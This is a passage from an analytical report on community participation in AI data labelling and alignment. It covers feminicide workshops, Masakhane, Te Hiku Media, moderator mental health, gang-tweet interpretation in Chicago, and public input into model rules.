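Gao and colleagues call the result a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that people negotiate so that a particular technology can work in a particular setting. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, could reach one, but it was harder for the English speakers, who lived as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and used different terms for these killings, such as "honour killing" and "dowry death". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. A Chicago mother who wants more warnings and a teenager who fears a false one might find no definition of aggression that suits them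 both.

The pay depended on the stage:

| Work | Pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| First workshop | None |
| Preparatory meeting and second workshop | 60 |
| The same, for people who also led a small group | 100 |
| Later labelling | 40, plus 50 to 150 for people who labelled five or more articles |

The researchers did not pay people for the first workshop because it was an introduction and 113 people had registered, more than the researchers' institutions could easily pay. Later, 28 people labelled between one and 60 articles each, averaging 15.5. Someone who labelled one article received $40. The person who labelled 60 could have received at most $190, or about $3 an article. The team chose this structure to recognise extra work without paying purely by volume, since some people spent longer on each article or helped in other ways.

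Participants had no say in these amounts. The researchers considered asking them but decided that budgets and payment rules left too little to discuss. They announced that the labelling would be paid but did not say how much, and some of the money arrived late. Feedback on the pay was mostly positive, though Gao and colleagues note that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

In other respects the project gave participants much more control than a consultation usually does. They supplied articles, led discussions and could choose how much of this distressing work to take on. Two later proposed a study of the disagreements in the dataset. The workshops also invited people to consider whether AI should have any role. One participant hoped the process would teach people to read the news so critically that "the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary".

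Nobody has yet had to act on that hope, because the project has not reached the point where participants might want to stop a finished tool and the team might want to release it. The researchers still analysed the discussions and produced each revised list. They recruited people because of their work on the subject and didn't set out to find survivors or bereaved families, who may have different views about what a report should reveal. Journalists, however, were affected in a second way, because a future tool might judge their articles.

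### Masakhane and the cost of openness

Members of Masakhane, a volunteer network for translating African languages, also chose what to build. The network began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning school, according to *Masakhane* (2020). In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) describe how it accepted people without qualifications, gave them tutorials and showed them how to train models on a free online service. Members picked the languages they cared about. One Nigerian group translated its own religious stories and university theses into Yoruba and Igbo so that models would learn from writing that represented its culture.

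Speakers of the languages also found problems that the standard test had missed. Eleven members, often with help from family or friends, evaluated 707 machine translations in ten days. The test used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human version from 0 to 100. The Igbo and Yoruba systems scored similarly, 35 and 39, on religious texts like those used for training. When translations of a COVID-19 survey were scored against the speakers' corrections, Igbo fell to 12 while Yoruba rose to 86. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the low Igbo score partly to the language's many dialects, which the training data had mixed together.

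Members had a great deal of control over how they made the systems but almost none over how others used them, because the network published its data, code and models openly. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies could profit from this work and become the accepted authorities on African languages. A company's translator might still be useful to speakers, and open data helps African researchers who could not afford to buy it. But members who later change their minds about sharing can't take back copies that others already have.

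Masakhane's members voted on what the network discussed, but people could become members only if they heard about an online machine-learning project and had the time and internet connection to join. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) praises Masakhane's success but argues that researchers should first discuss their goals with the communities that speak each language. It also points out that speakers may not know enough about the available technologies to choose between them, so the discussion would need to include some teaching.

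### Te Hiku Media and Indigenous data sovereignty

Te Hiku Media, the organisation behind the ten-day Māori recording drive, took the opposite approach to sharing. It follows the principle of Indigenous data sovereignty, that Indigenous peoples should govern the data that come from them or concern them. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, stresses that this right belongs mainly to groups. One person can agree to a recording of their own voice, but their consent doesn't cover the effect that a program trained on it may have on how everyone hears and speaks the language.

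The tribes of New Zealand's far north founded Te Hiku more than 30 years ago to revive Māori, which the government had suppressed for decades. Its archive holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speech. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku trains its models only on material that people have agreed to contribute, and the contributors keep ownership. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026) reports that Te Hiku's speech-recognition program is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech.

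Outsiders can use some of Te Hiku's tools, but only on its terms. Its licence is named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori concept of guardianship. Kukutai explains that anyone who wants access to Te Hiku's language-processing service must sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, for mining Māori data or for building their own collections of Māori text or speech. Te Hiku can therefore refuse a company before the company has a copy, a power that Masakhane gave up.

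The agreement binds only the people who sign it. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Te Hiku can keep its archive out of a company's products, but it can't stop the company from finding Māori speech or text elsewhere and making money from the language. According to IEEE Spectrum, ChatGPT already writes fluently in the standard Māori taught in schools. OpenAI also released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, which Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* describes as a case of colonisation.

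Some outside groups now share part of the control. Google worked with the Māori Language Commission to get place names right for a new voice in Google Maps. In *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*, Google names the Commission as the first guardian of the Māori word list and promises a wider group of custodians later. This gives the Commission authority over the words, while Google keeps control of the product.

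Control is also expensive. Te Hiku had raised $15 million by 2022, according to Mahelona's (2022) slides, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*. The New Zealand government is funding Te Hiku's seven-year Papa Reo project, which, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, should let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools. At the University of Waikato, the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan has held back a synthetic voice based on a local speaker while he discusses with three tribes how they might become its guardians. A company donated the web hosting and computing power to run the voice, but only for a year.

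### A ledger of who changed what

Most participants have much less power than Te Hiku and must take a team's word for what became of their suggestions. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a shared digital record, or ledger, that would let them check. It would work like this:

1. The team records each contribution, such as a label or a complaint, with the terms of consent and pay.
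2. When developers change the data, the model or a policy, they link the change to the contributions that prompted it.
3. They write a repeatable test of whether the change worked, and run it again on every new version.
4. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" to restrict or pause that function until the developers fix it.
5. When a participant's test catches a fault, the participant earns credits, which the organisation can agree to turn into money.

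Suppose a Chicago interpreter had objected that posts from frightened people should not count as aggression. The team would have recorded his objection in the ledger. If it had then created a separate category for fear, it would have linked that category to his objection and tested each new classifier on a set of posts from frightened people. If it had done nothing, an outside reviewer could have seen in the ledger that no change was linked to his objection.

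A link would show only what the developers say prompted a change, and they could leave out contributions they found inconvenient. The voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it, through a contract or its own release procedure. A ledger could make it much easier to prove that an organisation broke a promise, but someone would still have to persuade the organisation to make that promise.

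Mushkani examined public documents from four urban-planning projects to see what a ledger would add. Only one project gave its terms of pay, and none fully explained which contributions had led to which changes. The teams may have done more than the documents show. Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public system, and Mushkani has checked only that sample entries fit the proposed format.

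A detailed record also creates risks. An organisation could use it to identify people who complain, and participants could submit poor tests to collect credits. Mushkani suggests pseudonyms and independent audits. Pseudonyms might not be enough in Chicago, where only two people interpreted the tweets, so a rival gang might work out which of them had explained a particular one.

### What the stronger cases share

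The feminicide workshops, Masakhane and Te Hiku gave people different kinds of control but shared several conditions. Each could draw on a network or organisation, rather than only on people recruited for one study. Participants joined while important choices were still open. They learned enough about the technology to question it or, in the two language projects, to build it. They also broadly agreed on an aim, whether that was better reporting or the survival of a language.

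How much control people had also depended on time and resources. The workshops and labelling took ten months, and running separate workshops in Spanish and English doubled much of the organisers' work. Masakhane relied on volunteers and free computing, and a Google Cloud grant helped it build models for the languages with larger datasets. Te Hiku was the only group that had both long-term funding and legal control of data that other people wanted, and the only one that could refuse outsiders.

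Three cases can't show which of these conditions is essential, especially since people are more likely to write about projects that went well. A community might have an organisation, money and a common aim and still lose control to a larger partner. But the conditions help explain the Chicago project. A local organisation existed, but its role was to choose the interpreters. The researchers held the funding and the technical skills. The tweets were public, so the young people who wrote them couldn't withhold them.

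The researchers did need the two interpreters' knowledge of what the tweets meant, so the organisation that recruited the interpreters could have asked for a written agreement on the categories and the use of the classifier before the work started. It would have had less to bargain with later, because the students learned from each explanation and the team needed the interpreters less often.

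## Costs and dangers to those who label and those who are labelled

A written agreement could also have covered how the work might harm people. The two interpreters in Chicago read threats and messages of grief from neighbourhoods much like their own, and explained them to outsiders. The young people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to any of this, and they could come under suspicion if the police obtained the labels.

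### Pay and credit

Frey and colleagues say that Columbia hired the two men, but not what it paid them. In the acknowledgements, they thank "our domain experts" without naming them, then thank four other people by name. Gao and colleagues list dozens of their workshop participants. Anonymity may well have protected the young men, but it left them without public credit. A man rebuilding his life after leaving a gang can't easily show an employer an article that doesn't name him. Frey's team could have given each man a private reference, or let him decide whether to be named.

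Gao and colleagues worried that relying on volunteers' goodwill would favour people who could afford to work unpaid, and would encourage activists to sacrifice themselves for the cause. In a survey, their participants asked for training, mentoring and public recognition as well as money.

People who label data for companies often have little security. The Data Workers' Inquiry trains them to investigate their own workplaces and publish the results as reports, comics or films. In one set of inquiries, 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany chose their own questions and studied conditions with colleagues. Alexis Chávez examined how Amazon's crowdwork site pays some workers in gift cards, which makes them more dependent on it. Mophat Okinyi studied what happened after the labelling platform Remotasks closed thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024. A later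 inquiry, *Unveiling* (Berhane, 2026), covers TikTok workers in London who face outsourcing and layoffs.

These inquiries are good evidence of problems that outside researchers might not think to ask about, but they don't show how common those problems are, because the workers didn't survey a random sample. Surveys give some idea of scale. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, found that only 23% of the American data workers it surveyed had health insurance from their employer.

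Companies dispute some of this. Scale AI, which supplies labelled data, told AFP (2025) that it pays at least the minimum wage in every country where it operates. The minimum wage is a poor measure of what to pay someone for knowledge that the team can't get elsewhere, though it may be a reasonable floor for a task that anyone could do.

### Labelling a war in your own country

The closest recent parallel to the Chicago work is from Kenya and Sudan. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) describes how eleven peace and human rights workers helped build classifiers for divisive posts about their own countries. The Kenyan group looked for language that turns people against each other, and the Sudanese group looked for hate speech. The participants helped define the categories, labelled thousands of posts and met online to discuss their disagreements.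 The researchers interviewed ten of the eleven before and after the project.

Several participants said afterwards that the work had weighed on them more than they expected. This was especially true of the Sudanese participants, who were reading posts from an ongoing war, sometimes just after an atrocity. More than one participant said the work had changed how they behaved online.

They also found the work absorbing. One said, "I love it. I love it," and several looked forward to the next batch. Many valued the discussions most, because they had to explain to one another why they had read a post a certain way. People can be distressed and satisfied by the same work, so a team that asks only whether they enjoyed it could miss the harm. This evidence comes from interviews with volunteers who already cared about the subject, and nobody measured their mental health.

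Many had also joined to learn about AI. They ended up with a better understanding of what classifiers can do, but few gained technical skills, because they had little contact with the data scientists who trained the models, and most wanted more. People who take part partly to improve their prospects lose out in this way even if the project pays them properly.

People whose jobs depend on reviewing such posts have less freedom to stop. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Mental Health in Content Moderation*, a former Facebook moderator describes fleeing the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, and finding work in Kenya in 2021. The job included reviewing content about atrocities against other Tigrayans. A company needs moderators who know the language and the conflict, and those people are the most likely to have lost someone in it.

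Frey and colleagues don't report how the work affected the Chicago interpreters, who had also been exposed to violence. It may well have been painful at times, since the tweets expressed grief for real people, but there is no direct evidence either way.

### What studies of moderators found

Larger studies cover content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Many moderators see killings and child abuse for hours a day, far worse than anything in a set of 185 tweets. Their rates of illness therefore don't apply to the Chicago interpreters, but the studies help show which working conditions make distress worse.

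Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. The research team included former moderators, one of them a clinical psychologist. On a ten-question scale, 55% of those surveyed had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. More than a quarter said they were still using drugs or medication to cope. Gebrekidan (2024) had described this problem from inside the industry in *Content moderation*.

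The average distress score was 21.9, compared with 10.7 in an earlier survey of 160 moderators on other continents. Part of this gap may come from recruitment. Abdelkadir and colleagues advertised in moderators' online groups, where unhappy workers may be more likely to reply, while the earlier survey recruited from a technology company's pool of moderators. Former TikTok moderators were also more distressed than current ones, with scores of 21.1 and 17.2. The researchers take this as a sign of lasting damage, which their interviews support, but the most distressed moderators may have been the first to leave.

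Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used more specific measures and a comparison group. They surveyed 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. In the Seattle area, they also compared 19 moderators with 26 data labellers and technical-support workers who didn't expect to see distressing material. Trained interviewers assessed everyone in both Seattle groups for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

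| Group | Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | PTSD, by clinical interview | Probable depression, by questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 international moderators | 25.9% | No interviews | 48.5% |
| 19 Seattle moderators | 26.3% | 1 person | 42.1% |
| 26 Seattle labellers and support workers | 15.4% | Nobody | 30.8% |

Five of the Seattle moderators appeared to have PTSD based on their questionnaire answers, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. Figures from questionnaires can therefore overstate how many people have the disorder. In the interviews, the moderators still had more severe symptoms than the comparison group and were more likely to have a current mood disorder. Because there were only 45 people, the size of these differences is uncertain.

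The two teams disagree somewhat about the cause. Abdelkadir and colleagues found more distress among people who saw harmful content more often. In the international sample, Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours of distressing content after accounting for other aspects of the job. However, one of those aspects was how much people's intrusive memories of the content upset them. Exposure may cause harm through those memories, so the finding doesn't show that the amount of content is unimportant.

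African moderators also described problems with their working conditions, including misleading job advertisements, expired work permits and low pay. They often distrusted the counsellors their employers provided, because what they said in private had reached their managers. One moderator calculated that the two therapists on duty could see 42 people a day, while more than 200 people worked the shift.

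Confidentiality agreements also stopped them from talking about their work. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more severe symptoms of PTSD and depression. Silence may have worsened the symptoms, or moderators with worse symptoms may have withdrawn from others.

The researchers on the Chicago project had good reason to keep the interpreters from discussing tweets with friends, who might know the writers. But a team that asks for secrecy should also give the interpreters someone to talk to, preferably a counsellor who doesn't report to the researchers.

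### Speaking for neighbours, and about them

An insider may also feel responsible for everyone the labels affect. Participants in Kenya and Sudan spoke of a "moral responsibility" to get the labels right. In Chicago this responsibility fell on two men, who explained what the tweets meant. If the program had wrongly flagged a teenager, his family might have blamed them, even though the researchers chose the categories.

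Muhumuza and colleagues warn that hiring annotators from targeted groups could shift the burden of moderation onto the people the posts hurt most. They base this on the nature of the work, not on measurements. The studies of moderators make the warning plausible, though none compares members of a targeted group with outsiders who read the same posts.

Explaining other people's posts could also be dangerous. One of the tweets the young men interpreted warned against informing on a partner. Explaining that the "Jay Smokin" tweet boasted about a killing goes well beyond translating slang, and a gang member might see little difference between telling a university what a rival's tweet meant and telling the police.

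Frey and colleagues mention no reprisals against either man, so this danger remains hypothetical. Fear of reprisals is better documented among moderators. Some of the moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed feared being targeted for their work, especially in regions with a lot of conflict. The researchers kept survey participants' countries private because employers or platforms might retaliate. One former moderator said that companies had blacklisted him for suing his employer.

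### The people who wrote the tweets

The two interpreters could accept the job, ask questions or leave, but the 279 people whose accounts made up the later Chicago dataset had no such choice. The researchers started from the account of Gakirah Barnes, who was dead, and collected public tweets without asking the people who wrote them.

People who post publicly accept that strangers may read their posts, but not necessarily that a university will store them, ask a former gang member to explain them and use the explanations to train a program. Many tweets in the dataset were hard for outsiders to understand, which gave their writers some privacy even on a public site until the interpreters explained what the tweets meant.

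Hiring insiders doesn't solve this problem. The two men could consent to their own work, but the writers hadn't chosen them as representatives and may never have heard of them. Some writers may have belonged to gangs that the men had once opposed. As the Māori example showed, one person's consent doesn't cover everyone else the data concerns.

Researchers could reply that asking everyone for consent would have defeated the purpose, because many of the writers would have ignored a message from a university and those planning revenge would have been especially likely to refuse. A message could also have endangered someone if a rival saw it. These are good reasons to think individual consent was impractical, but they make other protections more important. For example, the team could have announced the project locally, let people remove their accounts, and given a group of young people from the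 area the power to stop it.

### What enforces the safeguards

Frey and colleagues describe three protections. They removed identifying details from the tweets they published, apart from Barnes's, and made them unsearchable. Anyone who wants the data must apply to the lab and sign a memorandum of understanding. The team also refuses to share its data and methods with the police, and works with community organisations instead.

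Removing a name protects the writer from a stranger with a search engine, but less well from a neighbour. Someone from the area might recognise the writer of the "Jay Smokin" tweet from the two dead people it names.

A memorandum binds only those who sign it, and enforcing it depends on the university noticing a breach and acting on it. The people who wrote the tweets didn't sign it and would probably never learn of a breach. The refusal to work with the police is the researchers' own policy, so they can change it. In 2016 they still intended to offer their tools to government organisations, so they have already changed their plans once. A voluntary policy also wouldn't let a university ignore a valid court order.

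The safeguards do more to protect the dataset than to keep others from using the method. The published article explains some of the slang and emojis to any reader, including a police officer. The tweets were public, so a police department could have collected tweets itself and paid its own interpreters. Patton's lab later trained some law enforcement officials to read posts more carefully.

### When a better detector does more harm

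Frey and colleagues argue that insiders reduce bias and improve accuracy, and so help to prevent violence. They also recognise that the police could use the same data and methods for surveillance. So the better the young men did their job, the more useful the result would be to the police, whom the team didn't trust.

The Sudanese classifier shows how this could work. The test set contained 355 hateful posts. Based on the published scores, the classifier that participants helped build flagged about 324 posts, of which 138 were hateful. The better of two general Arabic classifiers flagged about the same number, of which only 93 were hateful.

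This is a clear improvement for a peace organisation, which wastes less time on harmless posts and finds more of the dangerous ones. If a government used the program to decide whom to arrest, the program would wrongly flag about 186 posts instead of 230, still more than half of those it flagged. But it would also identify 45 more writers of hateful posts. And officials might trust it enough to run it on a million posts, when they would never have used the weaker program. Greater accuracy could then lead to more wrongful arrests in total, even though each flag was more likely to be right.

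Several participants in Kenya and Sudan saw this risk once they understood what they had built, and feared that governments would use the classifiers for surveillance. Cheboi and colleagues still published both models openly, the Kenyan one in November 2025 and the Sudanese one in January 2026. They argue that peace organisations with little money shouldn't have to build such tools again, and that openness invites useful scrutiny. Both points are reasonable, but the models, like Masakhane's open data, can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

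An inaccurate detector is still dangerous. If it mistakes song lyrics for threats, it can lead the police to the wrong home, and if it misses real threats, it does not help a family afraid of losing a child. Parents in the neighbourhoods the Chicago team studied had strong reasons to want a warning system that worked, but they could want one without wanting the police to run it.

### How police used social media

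The Chicago team had reason to fear police use, given what police were already doing. Frey and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by the International Association of Chiefs of Police, in which 94.6% of agencies used social media in some capacity. That figure doesn't show how many watched individuals, since an agency that only posted appeals for witnesses would presumably count too. A more worrying report from the same year described New York police monitoring the accounts of children as young as ten, apparently with no official requirement to tell their parents.

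*Stop and Frisk Online*, a 2017 paper led by Patton, compared this monitoring to stopping and searching people in the street. One important similarity is that both may lead officers to treat a whole neighbourhood's habits as signs of crime. Officers may stop someone in the street because of how he dresses or whom he stands with, and they could single people out online for their slang, emojis and friends' names, even though young people outside gangs use the same language.

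Unlike someone an officer stops in the street, a teenager whose posts an officer has saved may not find out until someone uses them against him. By then he may struggle to explain a joke he made two years earlier.

### Conditions for taking part

The evidence suggests several conditions that a project should meet before it asks insiders to label posts like these:

- **Fair terms.** The team agrees pay and credit in advance, and pays for discussion and rest as well as labels.
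- **A real choice.** People see examples of the worst material before they accept, and can skip an item or leave without losing money they have earned.
- **Independent support.** The team limits the length of sessions and pays for a counsellor who reports to nobody on the project.
- **Protection from reprisals.** The team works out with each interpreter who might learn of their role, and doesn't ask them to explain posts by people who could identify them.
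- **Enforceable limits on use.** A contract says who may receive the labels and the program, and gives people from the affected community the power to enforce it.
- **A way out for the people who are labelled.** Writers can find out about the project, correct a label and have their posts removed.

Some projects already do part of this. The annotators for *ALTO* (2026), a collection of posts about online gender-based violence in Africa and the Levant, were native speakers who worked with local civil society groups. Before they began, a researcher taught them to recognise signs of trauma and to label in ways that reduced the strain. Gao and colleagues encouraged breaks and held weekly calls. Fewer than two-thirds of the participants in their later workshops then labelled articles on their own, which suggests that people felt free to stop.

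UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* sets out eight protocols for safer moderation, developed with more than forty workers in six countries. Responding to AFP, Scale AI said it already warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task and offers an anonymous hotline. The African moderators' distrust of their employers' counsellors shows why workers might not accept such assurances.

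The last two conditions are more controversial. Cheboi and colleagues want practitioners to help decide what a tool will not be used for, but open publication makes such a decision very hard to enforce. Many researchers who study public posts would also object to a right of removal, because a dataset that loses its most hostile writers misrepresents the conflict.

People who oppose gang prediction altogether would reject the whole list. In their view, good pay and counselling would only make it easier to recruit insiders for a system that shouldn't exist.

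## Whether community judgment can shape general-purpose AI models

A team building a gang classifier can at least list the people its mistakes would hurt, but a company making a general-purpose model can't, because people use the same model to write essays, interpret slang and summarise visits to the doctor. Nearly everyone is affected in some way, so no single community has an obvious claim to lead. A Chicago teenager, a nurse and a newspaper reporter might all have good reasons to want changes that conflict with one another.

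### Ratings, rules and tests

A general-purpose AI model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection, mostly without human labels. Later, companies ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the companies train the model to give answers that this program scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

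Companies also write rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, people write a list of principles, or constitution, and a model takes the place of human raters and uses the list to compare answers. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that companies have begun to publish their rules in successive versions, which at least lets outsiders see what has changed. Finally, in red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave and report what they find.

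*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) examines how much power these methods give people. Raters have very little, since developers decide what counts as a better answer. People who vote on rules can express broader views, but with no guarantee that their votes will affect the finished model. Testers may discuss their findings with developers, who decide what to do about them. None of these groups has much say over the model's training data, its uses, or whether the company releases it.

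Local knowledge is also easily lost. A rater from Chicago might know that the clapping hands emoji can mean shooting, but the company won't learn this if none of the questions includes it. If one does, the rater's choice is one among many thousands, and raters elsewhere may have preferred the other answer.

### Whom companies recruit as experts

Frey and colleagues called two former gang members domain experts, but AI companies have tended to use the term more narrowly. In September 2023 OpenAI invited outside domain experts to join a network of testers and help describe the risks in their fields and look for harmful capabilities. According to Suresh and colleagues, developers recruited such testers for fields they had chosen in advance, and typically wanted technical expertise as well. Someone who had learned to read threats to get home safely would have qualified only if a developer had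 counted that skill as a field.

Companies publish less about the people who rate answers. Suresh and colleagues found that most raters were crowdworkers or contractors, and that the documentation rarely explained who they were or how companies recruited them. Lived experience had a clearer role in separate studies, where researchers asked disabled people, queer communities and people involved in maternal health about the risks that mattered to them. These studies usually produced guidelines or tests, which developers could ignore. Companies may have changed whom they hire since 2024.

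### A layer between the model and its local uses

Suresh and colleagues think a "participatory ceiling" limits what communities can achieve by trying to change a general-purpose model directly. This is partly because companies have little incentive to share control, especially if they aren't liable for what people do with their models. But the ceiling would remain even if a university or a government owned the model, because its developers would still aim to serve everyone. A high-school teacher may struggle to say whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, but could say a great deal about an AI tutor in their own classroom.

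Suresh and colleagues therefore propose a layer, which they call the subfloor, between the general model and each local use. A union, charity or local government that knows one field would run it, and would provide shared data, tests and rules. One of their hypothetical cases is a program that listens to medical appointments and writes up the notes:

1. Patient groups collect recordings of speech in their communities' dialects and accents, and pool them.
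2. Each group names the errors it fears most. Black midwives, for example, might identify mistakes that could harm pregnant women.
3. The groups use the recordings to adapt a speech-recognition model, and keep testing it for those errors.
4. Local patients and staff decide whether their clinic should use the program at all, and individual patients can opt out.

A single clinic would rarely have enough recordings of less common dialects to do this alone. The same arrangement might suit violence prevention. Outreach organisations in several cities could share the cost of a test that checks whether programs mistake song lyrics for threats, while each kept its own guide to local emojis and made its own local decisions.

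A layer like this could also give people more bargaining power. In another case, a journalists' union pools its members' articles and demands payment from AI companies, which no single writer could do. But the adapted model would still inherit faults from the general one, and it would be harder to tell who was responsible for them. Suresh and colleagues also warn that an organisation with too broad a remit, such as representing the whole English language, would concentrate power again.

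*Decentralising LLM Alignment* proposes letting communities change a model's behaviour themselves. Alignment here means training a model to follow particular preferences or values. In one of its imagined cases, a game studio uses a single model to write dialogue for all its minor characters. A community often stereotyped in games trains a small add-on, which stores only the difference between the general model and the version the community prefers. The studio has to license the add-on, and the community can withdraw it if members object to a storyline, much as Te Hiku controls access to its Māori tools. Members who disagree can train their own version, so nobody has to speak for the whole community.

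For the other case, a chatbot that informs voters, the paper recommends some central oversight, with political parties and citizens taking part. If each party tuned its own chatbot, voters might hear only what they already believed. A gang classifier is more like the voters' chatbot, because the writer of a threat and the person it threatens may belong to rival groups and can't each have their own version of the label.

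### Asking a broad public

In the best-known experiments, researchers have consulted a cross-section of the public, not the groups a model is most likely to harm. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to choose rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't match it on race. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements that they or the researchers had written.

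Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores about 0.77 and becomes a rule, because the cut-off was about 0.72. If the figures are 95% and 50%, it scores about 0.48 and is excluded. This formula gives a large group of dissenters something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

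The scoring does much less for a small minority within a group. The smaller of the two groups had 386 people. Suppose a proposed rule would affect 20 of them because of a disability, and all 20 voted against it while everyone else voted in favour. The rule would still score about 0.95. One of the researchers' own opening statements, that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", is close to the spirit of design justice, but it is not among the 75 final rules.

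A broad public can still notice things that a company has missed. One of the public's final rules favoured answers that are accessible and flexible for people with disabilities, while Anthropic's own constitution had nothing so specific. Only about half the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The researchers trained a model on each set, and the one with the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well at maths and language. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its rules. According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

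*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating of a model's answer to a profile of the rater. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants rated answers in 8,011 conversations. A developer could use this data to check whether a change that pleases most people annoys a particular group.

A successor, *PRISM-X* (2026), uses the data to study how to tune models to each person's preferences. This may please users, but it does little for people affected by somebody else's use of a model. For example, tuning a model to a man who enjoys jokes about wheelchair users might make it better at writing them.

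OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. In follow-up work, OpenAI examined criteria for a good answer that participants had rated by importance and, in some cases, written. Participants couldn't see the criteria others had written, so someone who had spotted an unusual harm couldn't persuade anyone else. In the feminicide workshops, by contrast, one participant's explanation changed a category for everyone.

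OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* promises further revisions and investment in public feedback. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a continuing process for writing the rules of national models, drawing on political theory and participatory design. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that companies have explored democratic input without meaningfully adopting it. OpenAI's changes are a modest counterexample because public input altered the rules, though the company kept the final decision.

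*The urban right to AI* describes a Montréal project that instead worked with 30 community organisations, which spent two years helping to define what makes a public space inclusive. Their 634 concepts became six criteria, which the project used to collect 37,710 comparisons between pictures and tune an image generator. When residents tested the result, 700 judgments favoured the tuned version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100, more than half, were neutral. The thesis treats the neutral answers as a reason for more discussion rather than a fault to correct through training. The organisations had an advantage over the American voters because they knew what the pictures were for.

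### Models as annotators

Some researchers now use models to make judgments that people used to make. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* used six models from 2024 and 2025 to label posts about the 2024 American election. For comparison, 34 crowdworkers labelled a sample of 1,000 posts using the same definitions. The table gives kappa for three of the five labels.

| Label | Two models | Two people | A model and the people's majority |
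|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.28–0.46 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.26–0.37 |

The six models agreed with one another much more than the people did, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models are reliable. But the models matched the people's majority less closely than they matched each other. They could easily share mistakes, because models learn from much of the same text and these six also had identical instructions.

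The annotators' majority is a weak standard too. Annotators agreed with each other so little about speculation that even an excellent model would have struggled to match their majority. Their politics also had some influence on the labels. For example, annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to choose "hate speech". Only three of the 34 were Republicans, so a different group might have produced a different majority.

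Labelling 1,000 posts cost between $0.05 and $8.97 with a model, and the slowest model took half an hour. One crowdworker would take nearly eight hours and cost about $130.

### Asking a model to answer as an insider

A team might hope to get insiders' knowledge just as cheaply by telling a model to answer as a member of the community. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using four models, 16 identities and 3,200 people. They asked members of each group open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in America, and asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the group. They then told the models to answer from the group's perspective and measured whether the models' answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'.

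When asked what life is like for people with impaired vision, the models gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to what group members said themselves in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people. When told to give a visually impaired person's view of immigration, GPT-4 gave an answer about not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border, though a blind voter's opinion of immigration may have nothing to do with eyesight.

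Wang and colleagues blame the way developers train models. Online text rarely records its writer's identity, and when it mentions a group, the writer may well be an outsider. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which leaves out less common views. When asked the same question 100 times, GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on a scale, and its answers varied less than people's. Making its output more random didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man" in the prompt brought answers somewhat closer to those of Black men.

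On labelling tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, the researchers didn't find that models resembled outsiders more than insiders, and identity made little difference to the answers. Their results are therefore a stronger argument against using models as interview subjects than against using them as annotators, though the models' answers were still less varied than people's.

### How disabled people and models judged ableism

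Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested judgments that depend more directly on experience. They collected 200 comments, 175 of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). They then compared scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, from 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four models.

| Average score from | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
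|---|---|---|---|
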